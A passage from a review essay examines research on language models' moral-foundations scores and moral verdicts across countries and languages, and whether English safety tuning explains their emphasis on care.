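| Mistral 123B | 32 | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33 | 1.14 | 0.47 |

Of the 202 tests Münker could compute, 143 showed significant differences between countries, although he writes that most differences were not significant. The answers from Qwen's small model differed between countries on all but two items and were also the closest to people's answers on average. Only Mistral's small model gave nearly the same answers for every country, and its answers were the furthest from people's. The two models are about the same size, so a small model can adapt to a named country if its training has prepared it to.

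A weaker version of the claim may still be true. With 50 runs per country and little variation between runs, even tiny differences become statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B's answers, for example, differed significantly between countries on all six authority items, although Münker's plot shows little difference in its authority scores. Naming a country apparently changed the model's answers, but not enough. Significance tests cannot show whether Qwen's differences were as large as those among people, or even in the right direction.

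Naming a country changed models' answers on authority and purity more consistently than their answers on care. Excluding Mistral's small model, the five others distinguished countries on 29 of 30 authority tests (six items for each model), 26 of 30 purity tests and 19 of 30 care tests. Models' scores on the binding foundations are therefore not fixed when someone asks about another country.

For care, the count depends partly on Llama's large model, which had no computable result on any of the six items. In the text, Münker attributes missing results to answers that did not vary enough, but in the note to his table he attributes them to too few valid answers. The missing results would be strong evidence of sameness on this foundation if the model gave the same answer about care for every country, but they would not be evidence either way if it mostly failed to answer.

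### Why Nigeria can fit better than Ireland

Münker's table does not support his further conclusion that the models represent Western countries better than others. The average distance over all six models is 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones. The models fit Nigeria (1.32) and South Africa (1.24) better than Ireland (1.96) and New Zealand (1.77). Leaving out Mistral's small model increases the African countries' advantage. These results are almost the opposite of what Zewail and colleagues found for GPT models.

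Japan has the largest distance of all 19 countries for every model except Mistral's small one, for which it has the smallest. Münker suspects that the models have trouble with East Asian moral frameworks, but the likely reason is again the overall level of the answers. Japanese respondents gave low ratings on nearly everything, and Mistral's small model apparently did the same for all countries, so it would match Japan best by accident. If the other five models tend to give high ratings, they would be far from Japan and close to Egypt or Nigeria, where people also give high ratings.

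Llama 3.1 8B shows why high ratings are the better explanation. Its distance of 3.84 from Japan amounts to a typical error of about 1.6 points per foundation. Japanese respondents average 2.73 across the six foundations, so if the model's scores were too low by that much, it would have to answer 1 to almost everything. Its distance from Egypt is only 0.62, and Egyptians' ratings are high, so its scores for Egypt are high too. This close match could come from a general tendency to agree rather than from knowledge of Egypt.

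A model can therefore match a country's scores well or badly just because it tends to rate high or low overall. GPT models that rate too low will appear biased against Nigeria, and Llama models that rate too high will appear accurate about it. Comparing how much weight each foundation gets relative to the others avoids this problem.

### Chinese and American models

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* compares models with people in the same countries, using both the models' own answers and the answers they gave in the role of someone from a named country. David Haslett, Linus Ta-Lun Huang and colleagues tested ten models from American companies, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and ten from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They gave each model the MFQ-2 and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable.

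Haslett and colleagues asked the models questions in English or Chinese and gave them a Chinese persona, an American persona or none. For the MFQ-2, the persona was just a statement such as "You are from China". They ran each combination 20 times and averaged the answers to each item. They compared the models with 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents on the MFQ-2, and with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents on the World Values Survey.

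They first standardized each person's or model's ratings by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's ratings. This removes any general tendency to rate high or low. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each respondent's, which for standardized ratings is the same as the ordinary correlation. It is 1 if the model and the person rank and space the items in exactly the same way, and about 0 if their ratings are unrelated.

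All 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the MFQ-2, their similarity to Americans was 0.175 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, a large gap given that overall similarity averaged about 0.21. When the models answered without a persona, there was no sign that this gap was smaller for Chinese companies' models. On the World Values Survey, the gap was about 0.3, and it was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones.

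The next table shows how much the similarity rose, on average, when one feature of the test matched the respondents' country.

| What matches the respondents' country | MFQ-2 | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Model's country of origin | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Switching the MFQ-2 from English to Chinese makes a model about 0.017 more similar to Chinese respondents and 0.017 less similar to Americans. Switching from an American to a Chinese persona has a slightly smaller effect. Making both switches reduces the gap between the model's similarity to Americans and its similarity to Chinese respondents from roughly 0.21 to roughly 0.14. This change is in the expected direction, but the model is still more similar to Americans.

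The prompt's language and persona had slightly larger effects on MFQ-2 scores when the model came from the matching country. For example, a prompt in Chinese moved Chinese models further toward Chinese respondents than it moved American models, perhaps because Chinese companies train on more or better Chinese text. On the World Values Survey, however, personas worked slightly better when the model came from the other country.

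A five-word persona is also a weak instruction. Andersen and Dichas described their Norwegian persona in much more detail and brought Gemma 4's scores considerably closer to Norwegian averages, although the word "moderate" may explain much of the change. Telling a model only a nationality, as the Chinese persona did, is a fair test of its estimates but not of everything it can produce.

### Care, not purity, separates the models from Chinese respondents

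To find out which foundations caused the American lead, Haslett and colleagues removed one foundation at a time and recalculated the similarity. The lead shrank only when they removed care, and it shrank by 0.056. American respondents rated care above every other foundation, as did both the Chinese and American models, while Chinese respondents rated it about average relative to the others.

Haslett and colleagues trace the American lead to care, but removing the care items reduced the lead of 0.175 by only 0.056, or about a third. Purity does not explain the lead, which is surprising if one expects English-dominated models to miss mainly the binding foundations. Removing authority or loyalty increased the American lead, by 0.028 and 0.015 respectively, so the models' pattern on those two foundations was comparatively favorable to Chinese respondents.

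China is an unusual comparison, however, because people in most countries in the 19-country survey, including Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, rated care above each of the binding foundations. A model that rates care highest therefore differs from Chinese respondents, which could make it look American, but it does not necessarily differ from Saudi or Nigerian ones.

The MFQ-2 also describes Chinese respondents less well than Americans. The average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. This can happen if Chinese respondents vary more among themselves, so that no single profile fits many of them. A model with no American leaning could therefore still match Americans somewhat better. But Haslett and colleagues found that the difference in similarity was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese averages,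 so this effect cannot fully explain why the models match Americans better.

The World Values Survey results do not have this problem, because the average Chinese ratings fit Chinese individuals better, as expected. The questions about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and taking government benefits illegitimately contributed most to the models' closer fit to Americans. Like Americans, the models judged homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and the other two less justifiable. Abortion and divorce contributed less.

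Refusals complicate these results somewhat. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused some questions in all 20 runs without a persona, so the comparison of models' own answers excludes them. The comparison with personas excludes only three models. The pattern of contributing questions was the same in both analyses.

### Where the American profile could come from

A company's nationality apparently has little effect on its models' answers. Chinese models rated care as highly as American models did and judged homosexuality slightly more justifiable on average, even though the Chinese government has required Chinese models to embed socialist values since 2023 and their developers know Chinese users well. Either these companies did not try to change such answers or their training failed to change them.

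Haslett and colleagues suggest three possible causes. About half of web text is in English, so Chinese and American companies may start with similar pretraining data. Companies in both countries also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and harm is the opposite of care in moral foundations theory. Finally, Chinese companies may have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this, and DeepSeek's model has reportedly identified itself as GPT-4.

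All three causes could explain high care ratings. Harmlessness training should raise care ratings, but Americans also rate care highest, so a model that learned its values from American text would do the same without safety tuning. Distillation could pass on either effect. A Chinese model distilled from an American one might acquire a profile that English safety tuning created, even if its own developers gave feedback entirely in Chinese. The language of a company's own feedback is therefore not enough to show whether English safety tuning influenced its model.

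Removing authority or loyalty from the comparison made the models look more American beside Chinese respondents, who rated loyalty highly. This fits the simplest version of the safety-tuning claim less well. If tuning raised care and equality and lowered all three binding foundations in relative terms, removing either foundation should have made the models look less American. The results are still consistent with a narrower claim, that tuning mainly raises care.

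More recent tests of models' own answers also find few exceptions to a liberal profile. Jurnalul's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică clară* reports that The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models. Almost all had secular and progressive values, and some were further in that direction than Sweden. The notable exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text published before 1931, whose answers were significantly more conservative, though still less traditional than the values prevailing in some Latin American and African countries. Training text can evidently shift a model's values a long way, so pretraining is a plausible explanation for at least part of the American profile.

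## Moral judgments and reasons in different languages

People who want moral advice from a chatbot usually describe a situation, such as a quarrel with a sister, rather than ask it to rate statements about obedience or chastity. A model's questionnaire scores matter to them only if the same priorities appear when it judges cases. Several teams have tested this in different languages. The language changes the verdicts, but there is little good evidence that a model judging in Hindi or Chinese reflects the priorities of that language's speakers.

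### Verdicts compared with those of native speakers

In the 2026 revision of their study, Farid and colleagues gave 13 open models moral cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two English collections of cases and one Chinese collection. A fourth collection, UniMoral, needed no translation because native speakers of each language had already judged its dilemmas. They used 194 of these dilemmas per language and counted the majority's choice of action as the right answer.

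The researchers scored the models with weighted F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and random guessing between two options gets about 0.5. The table shows the average score of all 13 models on the native judgments, and the scores of three individual models.

| Language | All 13 models | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
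| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Russian | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The two larger Llama models do about as well in Hindi as in English, but the other 11 models average only 0.24 in Hindi, far worse than guessing. A model can score this low by giving the same answer every time. If that answer is right in 30% of cases, its weighted F1 is 0.14, almost exactly what Gemma 4 26B gets. The low scores therefore do not necessarily mean that the models have English speakers' values and disagree with Hindi speakers.

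Scores on the translated cases also suggest that models can score low in Hindi for reasons other than their values. Qwen3.5 27B, the best model overall, scored 0.93 in Hindi on cases about justice but 0.13 on cases about excuses for not doing one's duty. It scored at least 0.77 on the duty cases in each of the other languages. Disagreement with Indian views of duty would not explain the low score, because the right answers came from English speakers. More likely, the model misunderstood the Hindi instructions or did not answer in the required form.

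One example in the paper is clearly a problem of comprehension. Someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. A model accepted this excuse in four languages. In Arabic, it rejected the excuse on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train people effectively and continuing would be pointless, although this is a reason to accept it. In Hindi, the model gave no usable answer.

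Weak language skills may not explain every low score. On the native dilemmas, models gave different verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian only 9% to 13% of the time, yet their average score was 0.18 lower in Russian than in English. Perhaps the models gave the same verdicts in both languages, but Russian speakers disagreed with English speakers. Or the models may have given more invalid answers in Russian. Separate figures for invalid answers would help distinguish these explanations.

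The Chinese collection is less informative. The models' listed scores average 0.52 in English, 0.51 in Russian and 0.46 in Chinese, so close to what guessing would give that the order of the languages hardly matters.

### Counting moral words

Farid and colleagues also examined which moral foundations are associated with a verdict of "permissible". They measured the moral content of each case with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which gives every listed word five probabilities, one for each of the original foundations. A word like "protect" might have a high probability for care and a low one for purity. Averaging the probabilities of the words in a text gives the text a score for each foundation.

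This method is quick and works on any amount of text, but it only registers which words occur, so "He was cruel to her" and "He was never cruel to her" get nearly the same care score. A case about a daughter who disobeys her father gets a high authority score whether the text praises or condemns her.

Translation is another problem because the dictionary exists only in English. The researchers machine-translated its word stems, then translated them back to check the result. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity between the original and back-translated words was 0.81 for Hindi but only 0.68 for Arabic. Even a good translation keeps the moral associations that English speakers gave the words.

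The researchers used 264,897 verdicts on translated cases to test whether each foundation score predicted that a model would call an action permissible. The care score did in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but not in Hindi or Spanish. In English, Russian and Chinese, approval was also more likely with fairness words and less likely with words for loyalty, authority and purity.

This apparent care-and-fairness profile may not be one, because purity words often describe violations, such as something filthy or degrading. A model that gives purity a lot of weight would then be less likely to approve when these words appear, which would produce the same negative coefficient. In Hindi, the coefficients were −1.58 for purity and +1.15 for loyalty. Taken at face value, they show that the words matter to the verdict, but they don't show that the model places a low value on purity and a high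 value on loyalty.

On the native dilemmas, care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. For this test, Farid and colleagues used the MFQ-2 scores of the people who had judged each dilemma instead of the dictionary, merging equality and proportionality back into a single fairness score. Only a few other foundations were significant. Fairness had a negative coefficient in English and a positive one in Spanish, while authority had a negative coefficient and purity a positive one in Russian.

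Three features of the test may help explain the difference between four languages and none. The MFQ-2 scores describe the people who judged a dilemma, and the models had no information about those people. The first of the two actions can also be the more caring one in some dilemmas and the less caring one in others, so a model that always chose the more caring action could have a care coefficient of zero. With only 194 dilemmas per language, the test might also miss a moderate effect.

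### The reasons models give

A model might give different verdicts in two languages but justify them in the same way. Farid and colleagues collected Qwen3.5 27B's explanations and had Llama 3.3 70B rate how much each one relied on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges an action by its effects on everyone's well-being, was the most common theory in five of the six languages. Its share ranged from 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, was the most common, with a share of 0.38.

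The researchers point out that the Hindi result would fit a greater emphasis on duty in South Asia. But the instructions often told the model how to reason. For one group of cases, the Hindi prompt told the model to act as an expert in utilitarian ethics and asked which action was best for overall well-being. Other prompts told it to consider duties or virtues. The shares therefore depend partly on the mix of cases and on how well the model followed the instructions in each language. It did not follow them very well in Hindi.

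An expert checked 20 English and 20 Hindi explanations. The average difference between the expert's ratings and Llama's was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. These differences are too small to overturn the results for the other languages, but the ratings are least reliable for Hindi, which is the exception. These theories also don't match moral foundations one to one. A utilitarian argument often appeals to care, but a duty can be one of loyalty, obedience or fairness.

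### Tracing answers to training text

Farid and colleagues tried to find out where these answers come from by studying OLMo 2, a mostly English model whose developers have published its training text. They used a tool called OLMoTrace, which searches that text for passages that match the model's answers word for word. They traced 26,382 English answers, 6,072 Chinese answers to the Chinese collection, and 970 answers to the native dilemmas in the five languages other than English.

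Only about 3% of the English answers matched the training text word for word, and the figures for other languages were similar. Most of the matched text was in the reasoning, and only about 1% was in the verdict. Correct answers contained no more matches than incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that OLMo 2 generalizes from its training text rather than copying moral judgments. This is plausible, but their settings capped the density of matches at 5%, so the method could not have found extensive copying.

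Most matched web pages were in the language of the answer. However, for Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, the ten most frequently matched pages were mainly in English. For Chinese, the top ten included articles about video games and a restaurant's interior. Many matches are probably stock phrases that could appear in a text on any subject, so they are weak evidence of where a moral view came from.

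For English answers, 96.4% of matched documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from the later training that teaches a model how to respond. Pretraining uses far more text, so it would supply most of the matches even if later training determined every verdict. We therefore can't infer from these percentages that pretraining shapes the model's values more than later training does.

### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

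When a user switches from English to Chinese, the model usually both reads the story in Chinese and reasons in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the input language and the reasoning language separately. They tested nine reasoning models in all four combinations, for example with an English story and instructions to think only in Chinese. They tested four other models only with matching languages.

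The team used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from the same Chinese collection that Farid and colleagues used. The models had to decide whether the author had acted wrongly. To measure the effect of the reasoning language, the researchers held the story language constant and calculated how much the share of condemned authors changed:

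effect = (|EC − EE| + |CC − CE|) / 2

When the stories were in English, the Chinese model Ernie 4.5 condemned 54.9% of the Reddit authors if it reasoned in English and 33.7% if it reasoned in Chinese. When the stories were in Chinese, the figures were 57.4% and 30.9%. Switching its reasoning from English to Chinese therefore lowered the rate by an average of about 24 percentage points. Switching the language of the stories changed it by less than 3 points.

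Ernie is an extreme case. On average, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of condemned authors about twice as much as changing the story language. But Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts flipped, and on this measure the reasoning language matters no more than the story language. The flip rates in the table are averages of the figures they list for the nine models.

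| What changes | Shift in share condemned, Reddit | Shift in share condemned, Chinese stories | Verdicts flipped, Reddit | Verdicts flipped, Chinese stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story language | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 18% | 16% |
| Reasoning language | 7.2 points | 6.9 points | 18% | 13% |

The two measures differ because flips in opposite directions cancel out. When the reasoning changes from English to Chinese, about 68% of the flips on Reddit stories go from condemning the author to excusing them. If 19% of verdicts flip, that is a net shift of about 7 percentage points toward leniency. When the story language changes, the flips are more evenly balanced. The reasoning language therefore affects a model's overall strictness more, but the story language is at least as likely to change the answer a particular user gets.

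The factor of two is approximate. The condemnation rates listed for each model imply average shifts of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Some of the listed rates must be wrong, because they imply that Grok 4's share of condemned Reddit authors changes by 19 points with the reasoning language, even though only 12% of its verdicts flip. Still, the reasoning language has the larger average effect in both sets of figures.

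Some models also did not follow the instruction about which language to reason in, particularly when the story was in Chinese and they were told to reason in English. Among the six that nearly always followed it, the effect was 5.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story language, so the difference was smaller but still present. Translation does not seem to be responsible, since the effects were 7.8 and 3.4 points when the team repeated the Reddit test on eight models using Google Translate.

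We don't know why reasoning in Chinese makes most models more lenient. Their Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, partly because Chinese is more compact, but they may also have considered fewer objections. In a small test with 30 stories, Li and colleagues told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. This reduced flips by only 12% to 33%, so the models were not simply adopting a Chinese persona that they could drop on request.

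### Stricter or more lenient, with similar priorities

To find out whether priorities change too, Li and colleagues had five language models rate how strongly each foundation guided the author of a story, from −2 (the author acts against it) to +2 (it is the author's main principle). They then used these ratings to predict each model's verdicts:

log-odds of condemning = baseline + sum of (weight × rating)

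The baseline is the model's general tendency to condemn, and the weights show how it treats authors who act on each foundation. A negative weight means the model is more forgiving of those authors. If language changed a model's priorities, the order of its weights should change between languages.

The order of a model's weights mostly stayed the same between English and Chinese. The rank correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. With seven weights, that is equivalent to about three swaps between neighbors. The baseline changed much more. For Reddit stories written in English, Ernie's baseline corresponds to a 55% chance of condemning the author when it reasons in English and a 33% chance when it reasons in Chinese.

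Care was the best predictor of verdicts, and in both languages models judged authors who acted out of care much more leniently. Li and colleagues separated family authority from institutional authority, so two of the seven weights are for authority. On the Reddit stories in Chinese, eight of the nine models judged authors guided by family authority slightly more harshly, much as most of them did in English. If Chinese led models to favor respect for parents and elders more, they should have judged these authors more leniently in Chinese than in English.

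Purity is a possible exception. On the Reddit stories, all nine models judged authors guided by purity somewhat more leniently in Chinese than in English. But purity's weight was small compared with that of care, and the five rating models agreed least about purity. In one Chinese story, two human raters gave purity the lowest possible rating, while the models' median rating was the highest possible.

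Individual cases can give a different impression, but they are not typical, because the researchers chose them for how much the verdict and moral ratings changed between languages. In one Reddit story, a couple who lost their home to their child's medical debts are staying with the wife's sister, who asks them to stop showering together. In English, a model condemned the sister for imposing a needless rule on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it excused her because homeowners may set rules and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families, which seems to show greater respect for household authority.

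### Bribes, tax evasion and DeepSeek

Even if a model's moral priorities are mostly stable across languages, its judgments on particular issues might still reflect the society that speaks the language. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Nattavudh Powdthavee tests whether models are more tolerant of bribery or tax evasion in languages whose speakers live with corrupt institutions. The nine languages range from Danish to Bengali. Powdthavee ran two studies with six models, and published the hypotheses and planned tests before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction.

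In the first study, the stories stated the institutional problem explicitly, and none of the hypotheses was supported. Ratings varied between languages as much for the control stories about personal relationships as for the stories about institutions. Prompt language had a statistically significant effect but explained less than 0.2% of the variation in all ratings.

For the second study, Powdthavee added versions that left it unclear whether the institutions had failed. The main planned test compared these ambiguous stories with the explicit ones, and the result was not quite significant (p = 0.086). Ratings varied more between languages for ambiguous stories than for controls (p = 0.007). Powdthavee also planned to test whether languages whose institutions differed more had ratings that differed more. The correlation was 0.16 and not significant. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee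 decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the results.

One planned prediction succeeded, which was that this correlation would be higher for ambiguous stories than for explicit ones (p = 0.036). For explicit stories, it was −0.28. But neither correlation was reliably different from zero, and the test treated the 36 pairs of languages as independent even though they came from only nine languages. Powdthavee also skipped the planned correction for running several tests. The idea that languages carry institutional experience is therefore still a hypothesis.

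Powdthavee suggests that safety tuning makes models respond alike in all languages when a story openly mentions corruption, and that responses differ only when it does not. This would significantly qualify the claim about English safety tuning, but the study included no untuned models to compare. Explicit stories also leave less room for interpretation, which could make answers more alike even without tuning.

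The clearest result is about DeepSeek, the only Chinese model in the study. The Western models are Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. The table shows average ratings from the first study on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher ratings mean more acceptable behavior.

| Stories and language | DeepSeek | Western models |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, Mandarin | 2.36 | 2.84 |
| Institutions, English | 2.71 | 2.94 |
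| Personal relationships, Mandarin | 2.12 | 1.79 |

DeepSeek was stricter than the Western models about institutional stories in Mandarin, and the gap was about half as large in English. It was more lenient than they were about personal stories in Mandarin, such as those about deceiving a friend. The second study replicated the strictness about institutions in Mandarin but found no significant difference on the personal stories.

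This could reflect greater respect for authority, since the institutional stories include civil disobedience and whistleblowing. Powdthavee thinks political content moderation is a more likely explanation, because other research has found that Chinese models censor topics related to corruption and government. The ratings alone can't show whether a model values authority or its developers taught it to be careful about the state. Stories about disobeying a parent or a coach could help, because they involve authority but not politics.

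Purity again proved hard to measure in text. Two language models coded the moral content of the answers in the first study. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.65 for loyalty but only 0.008 for purity.

### Survey questions about sex, divorce and the death penalty

The most direct evidence on purity comes from Vicario and colleagues, whose tests of GPT-4o-mini include questions about casual sex, homosexuality and divorce. As described earlier, the model rated how justifiable such acts are in the languages of each country's survey, and its answers made WEIRD and other countries look more alike. To measure this, the researchers calculated the distance between every two countries as the square root of the average squared difference over 13 acts. They did this once with people's answers and once with the model's:

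change = distance between people − distance between the model's answers

As an invented example with a single act, suppose people in two countries rate divorce 8 and 3, and the model rates it 8 and 6 in their languages. The distance between the people's ratings is 5 and the distance between the model's is 2, so the change is 3. A positive change means the model makes the two countries look more alike than they are.

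The changes between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were mostly positive, which Vicario and colleagues attribute mainly to the questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. Within each group, distances stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language, so the model did not make all countries more alike.

Some of this compression was unavoidable. The researchers put the questions only in each country's languages and never named the country, so a model has to give the same answers for Puerto Rico and the eleven countries surveyed only in Spanish, including Mexico and Peru. Its answers for Spain are nearly the same, because 95% of the survey in Spain was in Spanish. In Kenya, 86% of respondents took the survey in English, which brings the model's answers for Kenya closer to those for Britain. Shared languages can't explain the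 compression for countries like Egypt or Japan, which have no language in common with a WEIRD country.

It is less clear whether GPT-4o-mini is stricter or more permissive than people outside WEIRD countries. The appendix defines each difference as the survey average minus the model's answer, so a negative number should mean that the model rates an act as more justifiable than people do. The main text follows this rule for suicide, prostitution and the death penalty, where the differences for non-WEIRD countries are negative and the researchers conclude that the model is more accepting than people there.

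The reported differences for homosexuality, abortion and the other acts in that group are also mostly negative outside WEIRD countries. Under the appendix's definition, this means the model is more permissive than people, but the text describes it as more restrictive. The text also describes the model as stricter than people on tax cheating and bribery, even though the reported differences are negative. The researchers seem to have reversed the order of subtraction for some groups of questions.

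If so, we can't determine the direction from the signs alone. But the clustering around WEIRD values described earlier suggests that the model is more permissive about sex and divorce than people outside WEIRD countries. Haslett and colleagues found the same pattern for homosexuality and casual sex when they compared models with Chinese respondents.

### Agreement and conflict with the questionnaire

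The case studies agree most closely with the questionnaire results for Chinese. Haslett and colleagues found that switching the MFQ-2 from English to Chinese moved models only slightly toward Chinese respondents, and Li and colleagues found nearly the same order of priorities in both languages. Care is prominent in both the case studies and the questionnaires. However, the case studies cannot confirm the size of the care-binding gap, because a verdict on a story does not give a separate score for each foundation.

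The comparison is inconclusive for Hindi. High purity scores on the questionnaire and more arguments from duty would both fit a stronger emphasis on the binding foundations. But many of the models that Farid and colleagues tested did worse than chance on the native Hindi dilemmas, and poor understanding of Hindi could also have affected their questionnaire answers.

The results conflict most for GPT-4o-mini, which ranks purity much higher in Arabic than in English on the MFQ-2 but stays close to WEIRD values on divorce and casual sex across languages. Researchers could use existing answers to test whether its purity scores match its judgments on such issues, because Vicario and colleagues used all eight languages in Aksoy's study. If the purity scores reflect a value that guides its judgments, GPT-4o-mini should find casual sex less justifiable in the languages where it scores higher on purity.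 Eight languages are too few for a precise estimate, but a correlation near zero would be a reason not to use its Arabic purity score to predict how it will answer Arabic speakers' questions.

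## Whether English safety tuning causes the pattern

No published study seems to have given the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in several languages to the same models before and after safety tuning, so we can't tell how much of a model's care-binding gap comes from tuning. Experiments with political opinions, surveys and moral dilemmas show that tuning can change the values a model expresses, and that changes made with English data can spread to other languages. But they don't show that English safety tuning produced the high care scores, and several results suggest that pretraining matters too.

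Scores from finished models can't separate the two causes because each score is a total:

gap in the finished model = gap after pretraining + change from tuning

A gap of 1.2 could be 0.3 from pretraining and 0.9 from safety tuning, or the reverse, and testing more languages wouldn't separate the two. Researchers could separate them by giving the model the same translated items before and after tuning, then subtracting the earlier gap from the later one in each language. If the difference were 0.9 in both English and Arabic, the effect of tuning would have carried over completely, but if it were 0.9 in English and 0.1 in Arabic, little of the effect would have carried over.

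One obstacle to testing this is that models that have only been pretrained often don't answer in the required format. Weeber, Ceron and Padó excluded such models from their tests in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) for this reason. Measuring the probability a model assigns to each answer, as Andersen and Dichas did, would solve part of the problem.

### Comparisons between finished models

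In English, many finished models have the profile the claim predicts. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of behavior, most of which violate one foundation. Examples include a teenager laughing at an amputee and an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

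On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The difference was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. These judgments support the claim about English more clearly than the MFQ-2 questionnaire does, where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the binding foundations more than American volunteers did. A model can endorse loyalty in general but still rate a joke about an employer as harmless.

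Models from the same company tended to have similar profiles. Those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American averages than the newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kirgis considers this consistent with differences in tuning but acknowledges that the study can't identify the cause. Companies also choose different pretraining text, filter it differently and build models of different sizes. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American averages, but a larger model has usually been trained on more text and may also have had more or newer tuning.

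Kirgis suggests that the low loyalty ratings may come from training models to be honest. An employee who speaks frankly about his company's bad year is both honest and disloyal. Feedback that rewards honesty could therefore lower loyalty ratings even if no rater thought about loyalty. The low ratings would then be an effect of tuning, but not of training for harmlessness.

*AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) attributes high fairness and liberty scores in three finished models to reinforcement learning from human feedback, without comparing them to versions that lacked this tuning. It cites as support that the models scored higher than 52 human participants. But we would expect the same result if the models had learned these values in pretraining.

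In an older study, *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) found the opposite profile in models that were not chatbots. They gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to models built like BERT, an early language model. For each item, the model estimated how strongly the statement implied each answer option. The models emphasized authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did.

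These models differ from today's chat models in size, design, training text and how they answered, so comparing the two doesn't show that safety tuning turned conservative models into liberal ones. The scoring method may also have produced part of the profile, since most of the English models scored low on nearly everything in a separate questionnaire about personal values. Hämmerl and colleagues scored similar models by another method and didn't get a fully coherent moral profile.

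### Models before and after tuning

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) came closest to the missing experiment by comparing seven pairs of models, each before and after tuning. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios per foundation and examined its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. To find a "purity direction" inside the model, for example, they subtracted the average activations for other scenarios from the average for purity scenarios.

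They then fed the models Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation, and measured how far the posts lay along each direction compared with material about social norms. A large distance means the model clearly separates the foundation from social norms. All seven untuned models separated all five foundations, with distances of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Authority was usually the most clearly separated and loyalty the least. Models therefore learn to recognize the binding foundations during pretraining.

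The effects of tuning differed between model families:

| Model | Change in distance after tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care rose by 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | Purity rose by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five foundations fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |

Only the smaller Llama model changed as we might expect if tuning emphasizes care. However, recognizing a foundation is different from valuing it, since a person can notice disrespect for authority without minding it. The study also didn't compare languages, so it can't show whether tuning in English affects a model's responses in Arabic or Hindi.

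Yu and colleagues also added each direction to the activations while the models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. Tuning made the scores easier to raise in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B but two to four times harder to raise in the Qwen models. Tuned models can therefore still give answers that emphasize loyalty, authority and purity, as Gemma 4 did in Norwegian when told to answer as someone devoted to family and tradition.

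The best evidence that real tuning moves models toward Western views comes from surveys about global issues. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared nine open models before and after tuning on 2,556 questions from cross-national surveys. After tuning, the models' agreement with Americans rose relative to their agreement with people in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but did not change significantly relative to their agreement with people in Germany, Australia and Brazil. This looks like a shift toward Western opinion in general, not just American opinion.

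The measure is relative, so it doesn't show whether the models moved toward Americans or away from the others. In an invented example, if agreement with Americans rises from 0.60 to 0.65 while agreement with Nigerians stays at 0.55, the difference grows by 0.05. It grows by the same amount if agreement with Americans stays at 0.60 and agreement with Nigerians falls to 0.50. The questions also don't measure moral foundations, and the comparison doesn't show whether the language of the feedback caused the change.

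### Which part of tuning changes values

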